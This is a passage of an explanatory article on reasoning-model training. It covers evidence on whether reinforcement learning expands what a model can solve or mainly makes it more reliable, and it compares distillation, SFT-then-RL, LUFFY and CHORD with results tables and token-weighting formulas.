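Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that the training set-ups are not directly comparable. The RL runs started from models already distilled from R1, which had already made the easier gains from distillation. The Qwen3 runs started from models without that prior distillation, and the Qwen team's recipe for its smaller models includes an on-policy stage, so off-policy text can't account for all of the improvement. Some problems may also appear newly solved by chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time still has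 a 36% chance of failing it 1,024 times in a row.

In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL produced real gains at 128 attempts only when the original training had not covered the task heavily and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Training on such problems can extend what the model can sample. In the 20-step example, practice on shorter problems might raise the success rate at each step from 50% to 80%. The full problem would then go from one success in a million attempts to one in 87, so RL could begin to work on it directly.

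*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL enabled a model to reliably solve hard, unfamiliar problems within 16 attempts, although the original model could practically never produce a complete solution even in 1,024. Training the model to imitate its own successes improved results faster than RL at first, but the gains then leveled off.

An average can also hide such gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable as training continued, so the total did not show the improvement.

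The most recent work still finds that RL mostly makes a model more reliable. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), RL fixed 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model had got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. The original model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates out answers that improve only because the model now finishes within its token limit. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished eight attempts and got every one wrong. This test can overcount new knowledge, since a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Even so, the paper's subtitle sums up the benefits as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

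As of late 2026, the evidence indicates that RL can sometimes extend what a model can solve, but standard recipes on familiar kinds of mathematics mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and often fewer than 8 billion, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

### Teaching the student to follow the teacher first

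Developers can combine the two sources by training a student first on the teacher's text and then on its own text. This helped when Li and colleagues paired a student with a teacher whose way of reasoning was incompatible with the student's. The student that first trained on the teacher's answers stayed ahead of one that went straight to on-policy distillation, so the first stage did more than speed up early learning.

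But the first stage was also extra training that the other student didn't get. Giving that student the same amount of extra on-policy training would show how much of the lead came from the teacher's text itself.

### Mixing expert solutions into RL

A developer can also use both sources at once. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which adds one solution by R1 to seven of the student's own rollouts for each problem. As in GRPO, each solution's weight is its reward minus the group average. If all seven of the student's attempts fail, the expert's solution gets a weight of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every weight is zero. The student therefore imitates most on problems it can't solve, from which it would learn nothing under ordinary GRPO.

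Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems.

| Training | Average of six mathematics tests | Average of three other reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy RL | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Adding SFT before RL improved mathematics scores but lowered scores on the other tests by 12.5 points. LUFFY improved mathematics scores without that loss and used 59% of the GPU hours of SFT followed by RL. LUFFY's advantage was clearest on hard problems with Llama-3.1-8B. With on-policy RL, the training reward fell to zero because the student almost never succeeded, while with LUFFY it rose steadily.

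In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined why plain SFT can make a model worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's solutions, which averaged 6,132 tokens versus 659 for the student's own. Accuracy first fell as the student lost its old way of solving problems, then rose above its starting level, and finally slipped as it overfitted.

Their method, CHORD, minimizes a mixture of the two losses:

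(1 − μ) × RL loss + μ × SFT loss

One version lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps, moving from imitation to RL. Another, CHORD-φ, keeps μ fixed and multiplies the SFT loss on each expert token by p(1 − p), where p is the student's probability for that token. This gives little weight to tokens with p near 0 or 1.

LUFFY also adjusts each token's weight. Its basic version multiplies the push by p, so unfamiliar tokens have almost no effect on training. Yan and colleagues therefore changed the factor to 0.1p/(p + 0.1)². The table compares these factors with plain SFT, leaving out μ and the weight LUFFY gives to the whole solution.

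| Student's probability for the expert's token | SFT | Basic LUFFY | Full LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Yan and colleagues increase the weight of unfamiliar tokens because these may contain a skill the student lacks, while Zhang, Xie and colleagues reduce it because such tokens may disrupt skills the student already has. Both methods still give these tokens far less weight than SFT does, so neither is well suited to teaching the student something to which it assigns almost no probability.

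Zhang, Xie and colleagues used 5,000 expert solutions for SFT and 20,000 other problems for RL. AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME, and MMLU-Pro tests general reasoning.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 |
| RL | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 |
| SFT | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 38.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 |
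| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 |

SFT beat RL on all three competitions but not on general reasoning. The SFT row shows the version with the best test scores, which favors SFT, and LUFFY was trained on fewer than half as many problems as in its original study. On a tool-use task with a small Llama model, expert data mattered much less. RL alone scored 77.1, CHORD-φ 78.5 and SFT 69.8.

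Teacher guidance can also increase the number of problems a student can solve. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 57.8% of 90 AIME problems within 256 attempts. GRPO raised this to 60.0%, a gain of two problems. A curriculum that used a teacher's help on problems the student couldn't solve raised it to 70.0%, a gain of 11 problems over the original model.

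### Could enough traces cover the student's own states?

Defenders of the on-policy explanation can argue that large-scale distillation succeeds because a large and varied set of reasoning traces may include most of the situations the student will get into, especially if the traces contain false starts and corrections that the student can learn from. The student also comes to write more like its teacher during SFT, so the teacher's prefixes increasingly resemble its own. On this view, the origin of the text matters only because it usually determines which situations the training covers.

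This could explain why SFT on R1's text works so well, but not why it beat RL on the same 32-billion-parameter model, since RL already trained that model on states it reached itself. R1's text must have added something else, most likely methods that the student rarely or never found on its own. More traces may also fail to help a student that can't represent its teacher, which is where Zhang and colleagues found that SFT fell short.

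The reply would be circular if researchers inferred good coverage from good results, so they would need to measure coverage separately. For example, they could measure how closely the student matches the teacher on student-written prefixes and on teacher-written ones. If coverage is the explanation, the gap between the two should shrink as the SFT dataset grows.

The benefit of a later on-policy stage should shrink as well. Thinking Machines gained 10 points on AIME from that stage after SFT on 400,000 prompts. Repeating the stage after SFT on 50,000 and 2 million prompts, with the same teacher, would test the prediction. Another useful experiment would be to remove the false starts and corrections from half the traces while keeping the problems, final solutions and total tokens the same. If those passages supply the missing states, students trained without them should do worse mainly after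 they make a mistake.
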